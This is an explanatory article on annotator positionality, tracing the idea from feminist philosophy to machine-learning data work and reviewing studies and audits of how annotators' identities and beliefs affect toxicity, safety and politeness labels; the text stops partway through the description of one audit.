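# Annotator positionality: how machine-learning datasets record, or leave out, who labelled them

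## What annotators do and what positionality means

Annotator positionality is the influence of a person's social position on the labels they give to data used to train or test machine-learning models. These models learn from examples, such as photographs labelled with the names of objects, comments marked as offensive or harmless, and pairs of chatbot answers marked to show which one a human preferred. An annotator is a person who assigns such labels. Dataset developers are the researchers or companies that design a dataset and publish or use it. The requester, often the same organisation, commissions the labelling and writes the instructions.

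On some tasks it makes little difference who the annotator is. Most people will agree on whether a photograph contains a face, for example. But competent people can disagree about whether a joke is offensive because of where they live, whom they know and what has happened to them. Tasks like this are called subjective tasks, and most of the argument about annotator positionality concerns them.

### From task to label

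*Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021), a short survey by researchers at Google, divides the making of a crowdsourced dataset into stages, from formulating the task to releasing the data. The requester first decides what to ask and how far annotators should rely on their own judgement. A platform may tell annotators to apply its content policy and set aside their own views (prescriptive annotation), while a researcher who wants to know how people react to comments will ask for those views (descriptive annotation). The requester sets out this choice in written instructions, which seldom cover every case. Denton and colleagues report that when the instructions are ambiguous, annotators tend to guess what the requester would say, because the requester supplied the data and the categories and so seems better informed. A label can therefore reflect what the annotator thinks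 the requester would say as much as the annotator's own opinion.

Developers then choose who will do the labelling. Some do it themselves or train a few specialists. Many hire through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where large numbers of people do small tasks for small payments. Clients there often choose workers by quality metrics, such as how many of their earlier tasks other clients accepted, rather than by social background.

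Each item usually goes to several annotators, since any one of them may be careless or may misread it. The developer then measures how far they agree. The simplest measure is the share of pairs of annotators who gave an item the same label. Its weakness is that people who label at random also agree some of the time, and they agree a great deal if one label is much commoner than the other. Krippendorff's alpha, a widely used statistic, corrects for this:

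α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose 40% of the labels in a dataset are "offensive". Two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset will then differ 48% of the time. If two labels on the same comment differ only 24% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when they label at random.

A low alpha may mean that the instructions were unclear or the work was careless. On a subjective task, it may also mean that people disagree, even within the same demographic group. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked online volunteers to judge how socially acceptable 300 everyday actions were. Alpha was 0.55 among the White volunteers and 0.52 among the Black volunteers, so the members of each group disagreed nearly half as much as they would have if they had labelled at random.

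The developer then normally combines the several labels into one, by majority vote or averaging. This step is called aggregation, and its result is usually called "ground truth". *The Consensus Trap* (2026) objects to that name because developers manufacture the result, rather than discover it, through a series of choices, one of the first being the choice of annotators. Some developers release only the aggregated label. Others also release the annotator-level labels (the individual answers, each tied to an anonymous annotator number) and sometimes facts about the annotators, such as age or nationality.

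### Where the idea of positionality comes from

The term "positionality" came to data work from feminist philosophy and geography. In *Cultural Feminism versus Post-Structuralism*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1988) asked how feminists could make demands on behalf of women without claiming to know what a woman essentially is. Cultural feminists, as she describes them, credited women with an innate female nature, while post-structuralists refused to define "woman" at all, which made it hard to say whom feminists were speaking for. Alcoff proposed defining "woman" by a position instead of a set of attributes. She compared this to a pawn in chess, which is safe or in danger, strong or weak, depending on where the other pieces stand. A woman's position likewise depends on other people, economic conditions and institutions, and changes as they do.

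Alcoff adds that people also interpret things from their position. In her account, women can become feminists without learning any new facts, by seeing the facts they already had from a different position. She does not claim that a position dictates what its occupant thinks, and she explicitly denies that women passively receive an identity from outside. She also treats the question as metaphysical, by which she means that empirical evidence alone cannot settle it. The later practice of recording positionality as a column in a spreadsheet is quite different from her use of the idea.

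In the same year, Donna Haraway (1988) criticised the "god trick" in *Situated Knowledges*, her term for the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere in particular. Vision needs an eye or an instrument that is somewhere, and Haraway argues that knowledge also comes from a particular position. People who admit where they are looking from can answer for what they see, and for her this makes objectivity possible. She also rejects relativism, the view that every perspective is as good as any other, as a way of "being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". She gives reasons for preferring the standpoints of oppressed people, but she does not think that they automatically see truly. She argues that their standpoints are not "innocent" and need criticism like any other, that seeing from below takes skill, and that identity alone does not produce science.

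Standpoint theory makes a stronger claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists Haraway among its advocates, along with Dorothy Smith, Nancy Hartsock, Patricia Hill Collins and Sandra Harding. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) argues that research should start from the lives of marginalised people, because the activities of those at the top of a society limit what they can notice about it. In an example she takes from Smith, women's care of bodies and homes frees men in ruling groups for abstract work, and the better women do it, the less those men see it as work. On Harding's account, the questions come from marginalised lives, but the answers may well lie elsewhere, for instance in the beliefs of policymakers. She considers this starting point necessary for the greatest objectivity, but not sufficient. She also argues that the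 thinker doesn't have to belong to the marginalised group, citing Hegel, who analysed the relationship between master and slave from the slave's position without being a slave himself.

Harding argues that when different observers repeat an experiment, the results tend to reveal the values on which they differ, but not the assumptions they all share. This applies almost unchanged to annotation. Ten annotators with the same blind spot will agree closely with one another, so a high alpha doesn't show whether they have one.

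Alison Wylie later argued in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003) that standpoint theory must not assume that social groups have fixed essences or that members of oppressed groups automatically know better. She distinguishes a social location, which a person has because of their place in a structure of power, from a standpoint, which is a critical awareness of that location and takes effort to achieve. In her view, researchers need to investigate which features of a location matter to each particular inquiry. The theory therefore gives a dataset developer no reason to expect that gender, for example, will matter to every labelling task.

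By the 1990s, many feminist geographers were recommending that scholars examine and write down their own positionality. In *Situating knowledges*, Rose (1997) describes trying to do so and failing. A Scottish, working-class arts worker whom she was interviewing joked to a passing friend that he was on Radio 4, a national BBC station. Rose could not tell whether the joke was about her tape recorder, her middle-class English accent or something else, and on reflection she was not even sure she had heard the station's name correctly. She calls the belief that researchers can fully know both themselves and the power relations around them "transparent reflexivity", and she thinks it comes close to repeating the god trick. People's positions take shape partly in the encounter itself, so researchers do not have a finished self to describe. Rose still wants researchers to situate their knowledge,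 while showing the gaps in their account.

### How the idea reached data work

Denton and colleagues define annotator positionality in a single line, as "how annotator social identity shapes their understanding of the world", and add that developers give, or document giving, relatively little attention to it. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a longer paper by an overlapping team, repeats the definition. The definition is serviceable but thinner than Alcoff's, because it leaves out the shifting surroundings that, for her, gave an identity its meaning.

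Santy and colleagues define positionality more widely, as the perspectives people hold as a result of their demographics, identity and life experiences. They also apply the term to datasets and models. A dataset has a positionality in that its labels match the judgements of some populations better than those of others. Annotators are only part of the reason. A researcher born in the United States who builds a detector of toxic language will probably start from American sentences, and the tool may miss an Indian insult such as "presstitute". Santy and colleagues call this a design bias, because it comes from the developer's choices, and distinguish it from social biases, which enter data from society at large.

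In a later study, *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed people who collect and label images for computer vision, both freelancers and employees of outsourcing firms. Clients expect these workers to be quick and objective. They concluded that the workers' positionality influenced their decisions, and that unintended social biases appeared when the client's instructions did not address positionality. *Discipline and Label* (2024) identifies a difficulty that better instructions would not remove. It follows Alcoff in holding that identities take their meaning from particular cultures and periods, whereas the purpose of machine learning is to generalise across them.

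### Identity, attributes, positionality and error

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using one word for several things. A person's identity is who they take themselves to be, and who others take them to be. Sociodemographic attributes are facts that a form can record, such as "female, 34, Nigerian". Two people can tick the same boxes and have quite different identities. Positionality is how someone's social position affects what they notice and how they interpret it, and this effect can vary from one item to the next. For example, an annotator's religion might strongly affect how she reads a comment about headscarves but have no effect on how she reads one about football.

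Researchers use attributes as a proxy for positionality because they can collect them. Santy and colleagues do this and call the proxy limited. Díaz and colleagues describe a case in which it would fail. In a study of Twitter images posted by gang-involved young people in Chicago, annotators with ties to the community gave significantly different labels from social work graduate students trained for the task. Local knowledge separated the two groups, and the usual demographic questions do not cover it.

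*Label from Somewhere* (2026) points out that developers generally either sort annotators into preset categories or infer their positions from patterns in their labels, and seldom ask how a person's position affected a particular judgement. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) tests a method of asking, called AXLE, which uses a language model to draw out annotators' own experience while they work. Explanations that appealed to lived experience increased most among annotators whom the researchers had not screened for the relevant experience, which suggests that people can reason from their position without belonging to the category a developer had in mind. This evidence is still weak, because the study is preliminary and its screening questions were coarse, so some of the unscreened annotators may have had the experience after all.

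A label is wrong when the task has a correct answer and the label misses it, and an annotator's background can cause such errors. Díaz and colleagues cite work by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty in which annotators decided whether a text stated a particular medical relation. Medical experts were more likely than non-experts to say that it did when it did not, because they already knew the relation to be true. Anyone can check those labels against the text. No similar check exists when a developer asks people for their own view of whether a joke is offensive, so two annotators can disagree without either being wrong. If the developer had asked them to apply a written policy, one of them might be wrong.

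### Ten annotators and one comment

The make-up of an annotator pool can decide a label. In an invented example, ten annotators judge whether a comment is offensive. Two of the eight annotators in group A say it is, as do both annotators in group B. The vote is six to four, so the comment goes into the dataset as "not offensive". If the developer had hired five people from each group, and each group had answered at the same rate, about six of the ten would have called the comment offensive and the label would have changed.

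| Pool | "Offensive" in group A | "Offensive" in group B | Share of all ten | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from A, 2 from B | 2 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 40% | not offensive |
| 5 from A, 5 from B | 1.25 of 5 (expected) | 5 of 5 | 62.5% (expected) | offensive |

The label has flipped even though no annotator changed their mind. If b is the fraction of the pool from group B, the expected share of "offensive" votes is 0.25 + 0.75b, which exceeds one half when group B makes up more than a third of the pool.

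The example is weakest in its rate for group B, which is based on only two people. If 75% of group B found the comment offensive, two annotators from the group would still both say so 56% of the time, and an evenly divided pool would on average split half and half. Two annotators are too few to measure how far apart real groups are.

The usual agreement score does not help either. Of the 45 pairs among the first ten annotators, 21 agree (47%), and any six-to-four vote would give the same figure, no matter who voted which way. The pattern appears only when the pairs are separated by group. Of the 29 pairs from the same group, 17 agree (59%), compared with 4 of the 16 mixed pairs (25%). This calculation requires each annotator's label and group. A reader who has only the label "not offensive" cannot do it, and cannot tell which pool of annotators produced the label.

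## How much annotator identity changes labels

Since about 2020, researchers have compared labels from annotators in different social groups, using hundreds and sometimes thousands of annotators. Most of the gaps they found between groups are small compared with the differences between people in the same group. The gaps can be larger when annotators judge posts that attack a particular group, and for these posts an annotator's beliefs tend to affect labels more than their race or gender. The studies report their results in different units, so comparing them requires a simple model of what determines a label.

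### The parts of a label

Suppose annotators rate how offensive some comments are on a scale from 0 to 1. A statistician could write each rating as a sum:

label = overall mean + item effect + group effect + individual effect + noise

The item effect is how much more or less offensive than average people find a comment. The group effect is how far the annotator's group rates above or below the overall mean, and the individual effect is how far the annotator departs from her group's average. Noise is whatever remains, such as slips and boredom. It also includes an annotator's idiosyncratic reaction to a single comment, because nobody can distinguish that from a slip unless she labels the comment twice.

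Suppose the overall mean is 0.40, the comment adds 0.25, the annotator's group adds 0.10, she rates 0.20 lower than her group, and noise adds 0.05. Her label is then 0.60.

To see how much each part matters, statisticians compare variances. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the variances of independent parts add up. Take two groups of equal size whose average ratings differ by 0.2. Each group then lies 0.1 from the overall mean, which gives a variance between groups of 0.1², or 0.01. If individuals within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3 (roughly, their typical distance from the group's average), the variance within groups is 0.09. Group membership explains

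0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 10%

of the variance between annotators. The other 90% lies among people who ticked the same box.

A gap of 0.2 is a fifth of the whole scale, and with 100 annotators in each group its standard error would be only about 0.04, so it would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But group membership is a weak predictor of any one person's ratings. If the ratings in each group follow a bell curve, a random member of the lower-rating group will give a higher rating than a random member of the higher-rating group about 32% of the time. Someone guessing an annotator's average rating would typically be wrong by 0.32 without knowing her group and by 0.30 after learning it. Single labels are even harder to predict because they also contain item effects and noise. If those add another 0.10 of variance, the group's share of the variance falls to 5%.

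The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, illustrate it with dialect. White annotators may on average be more likely to label African American English as toxic, but it does not follow that every White annotator is. In the worked example, a developer who assumed that everyone in the higher-rating group rates above the overall mean would be wrong about roughly 37% of them.

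A gap between groups can be real and worth worrying about even when attributes predict individuals' ratings poorly. Averaging many annotators' ratings tends to cancel out individual differences but not a group effect. A pool recruited entirely from the higher-rating group would rate comments 0.1 higher on average than an evenly divided pool, and hiring more people from that group would not correct this.

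### Race, gender and beliefs about race

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) separated annotators' demographics from their beliefs. They recruited 641 people in the United States, 13% of them Black and 85% White, and had each rate the same 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords. The annotators then answered questionnaires about their attitudes, including the Modern Racism Scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

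The table shows how some of these characteristics related to racism ratings of the anti-Black posts. Squaring a correlation (r) gives the share of variance explained. For gender, Sap and colleagues report Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within them. The gap in the worked example above corresponds to a d of 0.67.

| Annotator characteristic | Relation to racism ratings | Share of variance between annotators |
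|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.57 | 33% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.53 | 28% |
| Support for free offensive speech | r = −0.47 | 22% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.44 | 19% |
| Empathy | r = 0.29 | 8% |
| Gender (women rated higher) | d = 0.34 | about 3% |
| Race | not significant | – |

The shares overlap, so they do not add up to a total. Black annotators gave these posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and White annotators gave them 3.59 (d = 0.30). Race accounts for about 1% of the variance in this sample, and would account for about 2% if the two groups had been the same size.

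The 33% for racist beliefs is probably higher than a developer would see in ordinary data. Sap and colleagues correlated beliefs with each person's average over five posts, which removes much of the noise in a single label. Answering the questionnaire is also similar to rating the posts. One post demanded a "white history month", and whether a person believes racial inequality exists partly determines whether they would call that racist. Even so, a developer would have learned far more about these labels from a few questions about attitudes than from a question about race.

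The pattern depended heavily on the kind of post. For posts in African American English, the correlation between racist beliefs and racism ratings was only 0.09, less than 1% of the variance. Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts, though Sap and colleagues had expected White annotators to rate them as more toxic. For posts with swearwords, the best predictor was attachment to traditional values, with a correlation of 0.25.

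A second experiment was closer to ordinary dataset labelling. A pool of 173 annotators labelled 571 posts, and each post went to two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators. As in the first experiment, people with more racist beliefs saw less racism in the anti-Black posts, and annotators' race made no significant difference to ratings of posts in African American English. Conservatives rated those posts as both more offensive and more racist.

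Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with the scores of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers describe the comparison as a pilot.

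### Posts about the annotator's own group

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested what difference it makes to ask the people a comment might hurt whether it is toxic. Three pools of annotators in the United States labelled the same 25,500 comments from news sites. Members of one pool identified as African American, members of another as LGBTQ, and members of the comparison pool as neither. A third of the comments came from a sample mentioning African American identity and a third from a sample mentioning LGBTQ identity. Each comment received five ratings from each pool.

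The pools barely differed on overall toxicity. The odds that the comparison pool called a comment toxic were 0.957 times the odds for the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ pool had marked 20% of comments as toxic, the comparison pool would have marked about 19.3%. With 382,500 sets of ratings, even a difference this small is statistically significant. The odds ratio for the African American pool was 0.986, which is too close to 1 to distinguish from no difference.

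The gap was widest for threats, where the comparison pool's odds of calling a comment threatening were 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 times those of the African American pool. For insults, the gap with the African American pool reversed, and the comparison pool was slightly more likely to call a comment insulting.

The pools disagreed more about particular comments than these averages show. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating of the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the comparison pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The differences went in both directions about equally often, so they mostly cancelled out in the overall averages. Of the comments with these large gaps, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the pools' averages were equal.

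The model therefore also needs an interaction term between group and item. Suppose group B rates half the comments 0.2 higher than group A and the other half 0.2 lower. The average difference between the groups, which is the group effect, is zero, yet they disagree about every comment. A developer who checked only the average ratings would conclude that it didn't matter which group they hired from.

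It is unclear how much of the 12% reflects identity. With only five ratings per pool, chance alone would produce some gaps of a full point, and more of them on comments that everyone finds hard to judge, as comments about identity may well be. But recruitment may have hidden some real differences. The company that hired the annotators tested candidates on 50 example questions, explained their mistakes and kept the highest scorers, which would tend to bring all three pools closer to one standard. The researchers left ambiguous examples about the two identities out of the test to limit this problem.

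The Measuring Hate Speech corpus records both who its annotators were and whom each post was aimed at. It contains 135,556 labels that 8,472 annotators gave to 39,565 social media posts from 2019. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) used it to examine whether people see more hate in posts aimed at people like themselves. For 16 of the 29 attributes they could compare, annotators in the targeted group labelled differently from everyone else, seeing more hate in ten cases and less in six.

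Giorgi and colleagues measured how lopsided the disagreements were, using only instances where the two sides chose different labels. They subtracted the share in which the group saw less hate from the share in which it saw more, giving a score from −1 to +1. In most of the 16 comparisons the score was within 0.25 of zero, so neither side gave the more hateful label in more than about 62% of the disagreements. Some of the other scores were much further from zero, including those involving transgender annotators and targets.

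They then tested every combination of annotator attribute and target type, and 900 of the 1,950 (46%) showed a statistically significant difference. Language models prompted to imitate the same annotators showed a significant difference in only 65 combinations. Teenagers and young adults generally saw less hate than other annotators, while middle-aged and older people saw more. Men tended to see less, but for posts aimed at gay people they gave the more hateful label in 87% of disagreements (a score of +0.74). Annotators who identified as gay tended to see more hate than others, and those who identified as lesbian tended to see less. Transgender women and transgender men also differed from other annotators in opposite directions. A single LGBTQ pool like the one Goyal and colleagues used would average these groups together.

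The 46% figure is not an effect size. Giorgi and colleagues used a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.1), although they corrected for the large number of comparisons. Their tests compared sets of labels, and each annotator supplied about 17 labels, so a few people with unusual habits in a small group could look like a group effect.

*Activating the Annotator*, a small experiment from October 2026, found no significant difference in harm ratings between people with and without personal experience relevant to the posts they rated (p = 0.61). The posts were ambiguous and concerned immigration, religion or gender, and the researchers wrote them so that personal experience would plausibly change how someone read them. Half of the 104 participants had relevant experience, such as having migrated, and they felt that the posts had more to do with them than the other half did. With 52 people in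 each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

Talking about their experience before labelling raised participants' average rating on a five-point harm scale to 3.12, compared with 2.78 without the conversation. The conversation may have brought relevant knowledge to mind or hinted at what the researchers hoped to find.

### Offence, politeness, safety and everyday advice

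Most of these experiments concern hateful or toxic language. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, covered a wider range of tasks with their POPQUORN dataset. They recruited 1,484 people in samples that matched the United States population by sex, age and race. Some rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, some rated the politeness of work emails or rewrote them to be more polite, and others answered reading comprehension questions. The table gives some of the differences in ratings and accuracy after accounting for differences between items. The row comparing Black and White annotators combines two published estimates, because Pei and Jurgens compared each group with Asian annotators.

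| Comparison | Offensiveness (1 to 5) | Politeness (1 to 5) | Reading accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Black against White | +0.29 | +0.13 | −0.03 |
| Aged 60–64 against the youngest | +0.31 | +0.25 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Graduate degree against high school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Gender made almost no difference to ratings of offensiveness or politeness. Education had no significant effect on offensiveness ratings but a clear one on politeness ratings, with more educated people finding the same emails less polite. The largest gaps in the table are about 0.3 points on a scale that spans four points, less than half the gap in the worked example.

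These estimates are also less certain than they look. Pei and Jurgens's regression includes effects for items and groups but not for individual annotators, so it treats each person's 50 offensiveness ratings as if they came from 50 different people. If differences between individuals made up a fifth of the variation left after item and group effects, the true standard errors would be more than three times as large as those reported. The reported gap of 0.18 points between Black and Asian annotators, for example, would then not be statistically significant.

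Pei and Jurgens also infer from the offensiveness ratings that White people probably did most of the original labelling of Ruddit, the existing dataset from which they took their comments. Ruddit's scores correlated at 0.66 with the average ratings of their White annotators, but only at about 0.4 with those of their Black and Asian annotators. They may be right, but White annotators also supplied most of the new ratings. An average over more people contains less noise, and this alone would raise its correlation with Ruddit's scores.

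The differences in reading comprehension are differences in accuracy, because the passage determines the correct answer (although the official answers are occasionally wrong). Pei and Jurgens connect these differences to unequal schooling in the United States. A developer would have no reason to preserve them as differences in perspective.

The best-designed comparison of how people judge the safety of a chatbot's answers is in *DICES Dataset* by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023). They had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They later dropped 19 of the annotators for poor work, such as answering implausibly fast. In most datasets each annotator sees different items, so a group may appear harsh because it received worse comments. This can't explain differences between groups here, because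 all 104 remaining annotators saw the same conversations.

Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some annotator attributes influenced perceptions of safety more than others. By one measure of agreement, Latine annotators agreed with one another more than members of other ethnic groups did. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere disagreement from disagreement caused by carelessness or confusing questions. When they divided the 104 annotators by both age and ethnicity, most of the resulting groups contained only a few people.

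The split between the annotators and in-house safety experts was larger. The experts' label differed from the annotators' majority label in 34% of conversations, and in nearly all of those the experts chose "unsafe" while the majority chose "safe". The recorded attributes (age, gender and ethnicity) would not show this difference in training and role.

Ratings of everyday advice appear to vary even less between groups. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 dilemmas for *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to an equally frightened team. Each dilemma offered one action that expressed a trait, such as empathy or assertiveness, and one that went against it. Ten annotators from a pool of 550 chose between the two actions in each dilemma.

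Women and men both preferred the assertive action 49% of the time and the impulsive action 42% of the time. Women preferred the empathetic action 41% of the time, and men 43%. Annotators from England and annotators from the United States both preferred it 42% of the time. The widest gap between age groups was also on the empathetic action, which people aged 18 to 34 chose 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 chose 41% of the time.

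Individuals still disagreed, and some dilemmas divided the annotators almost evenly. In the model, the individual and item effects were substantial, while the group effects were close to zero. But Taubenfeld and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons, and few of their annotators came from outside the United States and the United Kingdom. They also averaged over hundreds of dilemmas, so gaps in opposite directions could have cancelled out, as they did in Goyal and colleagues' study. The result is good evidence against a general difference in temperament between these groups, but weak evidence about any particular dilemma.

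Across these studies, identity affects labels most when annotators decide whether a post attacks a particular group, especially when they differ in their beliefs about that group. It has modest effects on ratings of offensiveness and politeness in general text, where age and race seem to matter more than gender. For everyday advice, broad demographic categories hardly matter on average. In reading comprehension, identity is linked only to how often annotators make mistakes.

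### Predicting what one person will say

If annotators' attributes strongly shaped their labels, knowing those attributes should help a model predict the labels. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in 2023 with toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators, who had each labelled about 22 comments. Their basic model processed every comment in the same way but had a separate final layer for each annotator, which learned that person's labelling habits. They then added layers that everyone in a group shared, such as one for all the women. As a control, they built a third version with the annotators shuffled into fake groups of the same sizes.

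The model did no better with real groups than with fake ones. For labels given by women, its macro F1 score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with fake ones. Macro F1 runs up to 100 and gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic labels. Orlikowski and colleagues found no significant improvement for age, education or sexual orientation either. They also cite a 2022 study by Laura Biester and colleagues that found no significant differences between men's and women's labels on four tasks.

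The variance model explains part of this result. The computer had been given examples of each annotator's own labels, from which it could estimate how far she departed from the overall mean. That departure is the sum of the group effect and the individual effect. Once that sum has been estimated, the share that comes from her group adds no new information. The experiment shows that attributes are redundant when a developer already has a person's labels, but leaves open whether they help when the developer has none. Orlikowski and colleagues note that group averages can serve as a starting guess.

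In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for annotators the model had not seen in training. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, including the POPQUORN ratings of offensiveness and politeness and the DICES safety ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, to predict the label a particular person gave a particular text. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

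For annotators whose other labels were in the training data, attributes improved the predictions a little. The annotator's ID number improved them much more, and adding attributes to it gave no further benefit. For annotators who were not in the training data, attributes made a negligible difference.

The attributes had helped with familiar annotators, but Orlikowski and colleagues traced the improvement mainly to people whose combination of attributes was unique in the dataset. If only one annotator is a Hispanic man in his early sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies him as well as an ID number would. The model can then learn his habits without learning anything about older Hispanic men in general.

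Two of the five datasets were the ones in which Pei and Jurgens had found significant gaps between groups, and the findings are compatible. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, Black and White annotators' average ratings of anti-Black posts differed by 0.26 points, while the standard deviation within each group was roughly 0.9. A gap that small helps a predictor very little. The scoring method also matters, because the predictor had to name one category, such as a whole number from 1 to 5, and a shift of a quarter of a point often leaves the most likely category unchanged. A negligible gain in the score therefore doesn't rule out a small, consistent group effect.

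Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, dispute the 2023 result. They argue that about 20 labels are too few to train a separate layer for each annotator, and that single attributes are too crude. Their model combines many attributes, including political ideology, and learns to treat annotators as similar when they give the same labels. On hate speech, its F1 score was 0.725 (here out of 1), against 0.608 for a model with a separate layer per annotator. On toxicity, the scores were 0.645 and 0.543.

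Zhang and Çöltekin's additional results weaken the case considerably for hate speech. When they used a different program, RoBERTa, to turn the text into numbers, their model scored 0.710 and a model that saw only the text scored 0.702, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. On toxicity, their model kept more of its advantage, scoring 0.645 against 0.613. But they divided their data by text, so nearly all the hate-speech annotators in the test set, and about two-thirds of the toxicity annotators, had also appeared in training. With eight or so attributes for each person, many combinations would be rare or unique, and the model could have used them to recognise individuals, as happened in *Beyond Demographics*.

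The two teams also gave their models different information. The attributes in *Beyond Demographics* did not include politics. In Sap and colleagues' study of anti-Black posts, politics accounted for far more of the variance than race or gender. Political ideology might therefore help a model predict the labels of annotators it has never seen, even though age, gender, race and education did not. To find out, researchers would have to give a model that information and test it only on such annotators.

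## How often papers say who the annotators were

Researchers can look for differences between groups of annotators only if a dataset's developers say who the annotators were, and most developers say very little. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,901 labelling tasks described in papers from 2022 to 2025 in natural language processing (NLP), which builds software for handling human language. The papers reported the annotators' ages for 7.3% of the tasks, their gender for 8.3% and their political orientation for 0.7%.

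Also in June 2026, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found some demographic information in 71% of the NLP papers they read. The two results are compatible because the teams counted different things as demographic information. In studies like these, called audits, researchers sample papers, decide what a paper must contain to count as reporting something (the coding rule), and record what they find. A small change in the coding rule can greatly change the result.

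### The early audits

Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, read 164 papers, most of which used machine learning to classify tweets. Of these, 74 used new labels made by people. The papers' own authors did the labelling in 22 cases, experts in 16 and crowdworkers in 11. Another 18 of the 74 (24%) gave no information about who the labellers were.

Geiger and colleagues coded the papers generously. They took "we labeled" to mean that the authors were the annotators, and they accepted every claim of expertise. For example, they counted one group of students as experts because a paper described them as knowledgeable about emojis.

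Denton and colleagues cite Geiger and colleagues' audit when they remark that developers pay little attention to annotator positionality, but the audit supports this only indirectly. Geiger and colleagues considered recording the labellers' demographics but left the question out, noting that each added question made their team's work harder. They would therefore have counted a paper as saying who the annotators were even if it said only "Mechanical Turk workers labelled the tweets".

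*Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, 2021) counted how often dataset documentation gave annotators' demographics. The researchers studied 113 computer vision datasets published between 1994 and 2020. Thirteen were very heavily cited, and the researchers drew the other 100 at random from a larger collection. They looked for information in papers, websites, slide decks and the datasets themselves. Human annotators had worked on 63 of the datasets. The documentation described the annotators in some way for 40 of those 63, but gave their demographics for only five (8% of the 63).

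Most of those five gave gender and age, and two also gave ethnicity. One of the two was CAFE, a collection of photographs of children's facial expressions. Its developers reported that 100 undergraduates at Rutgers University-Newark took part, half male and half female, with an average age of 21.2. They gave the group's ethnicity as 30% White, 27% Asian, 17% African American and 17% Latino.

Developers disclosed much more about the people in the pictures. Of the 100 datasets containing images of people, 41 gave some information about those people's demographics. Many developers therefore knew how to record such information and thought it worth publishing, but they seldom did so for annotators. Scheuerman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the field values impartiality over positionality.

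The 8% describes an earlier period, since half the datasets date from 2011 or before. It is also rough, because one author did most of the coding and the team checked samples of one another's work without calculating an agreement score. In many vision tasks, such as drawing outlines around pedestrians, annotators' positionality can have little effect on the labels.

Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, looked outside machine learning, using a language model to extract information from 4,041 data papers (articles that describe a dataset) on subjects such as gene sequencing, medical imaging and climate. The papers appeared in two journals between 2015 and mid-2023. About 42% described datasets that people had annotated, and 97% of these explained the annotation process. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues list the profile of the annotating team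 among the items that need much better documentation, even though they counted any profile, however little detail it gave.

The annotation rates cover only the papers that had annotators. This matters when an item is rare. If 100 papers had profiled their annotators, they would make up 2.5% of all the data papers but 5.9% of those with annotators.

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues also found that papers consistently included the items explicitly requested in the journals' submission guidelines; for example, 97% gave recommended uses for the data. This suggests that authors supply information when a publisher requests it, although these items may also be easier to write about than the people who did the labelling.

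### Using a language model to read 1,603 papers

Kunilovskaya and colleagues carried out the most detailed of these audits. They searched the main NLP conferences and one journal for papers from 2018 to 2025 whose titles or abstracts contained any of 34 terms, such as "crowdsourcing" or "human evaluation". They found 1,603 papers that described human annotation.

They counted tasks rather than papers, because one paper may use different people for different jobs. If students label tweets for sentiment and crowdworkers rate a model's summaries, the paper contains two tasks, and it may describe the students carefully without describing the crowdworkers at all. The 1,603 papers contained 2,667 tasks.

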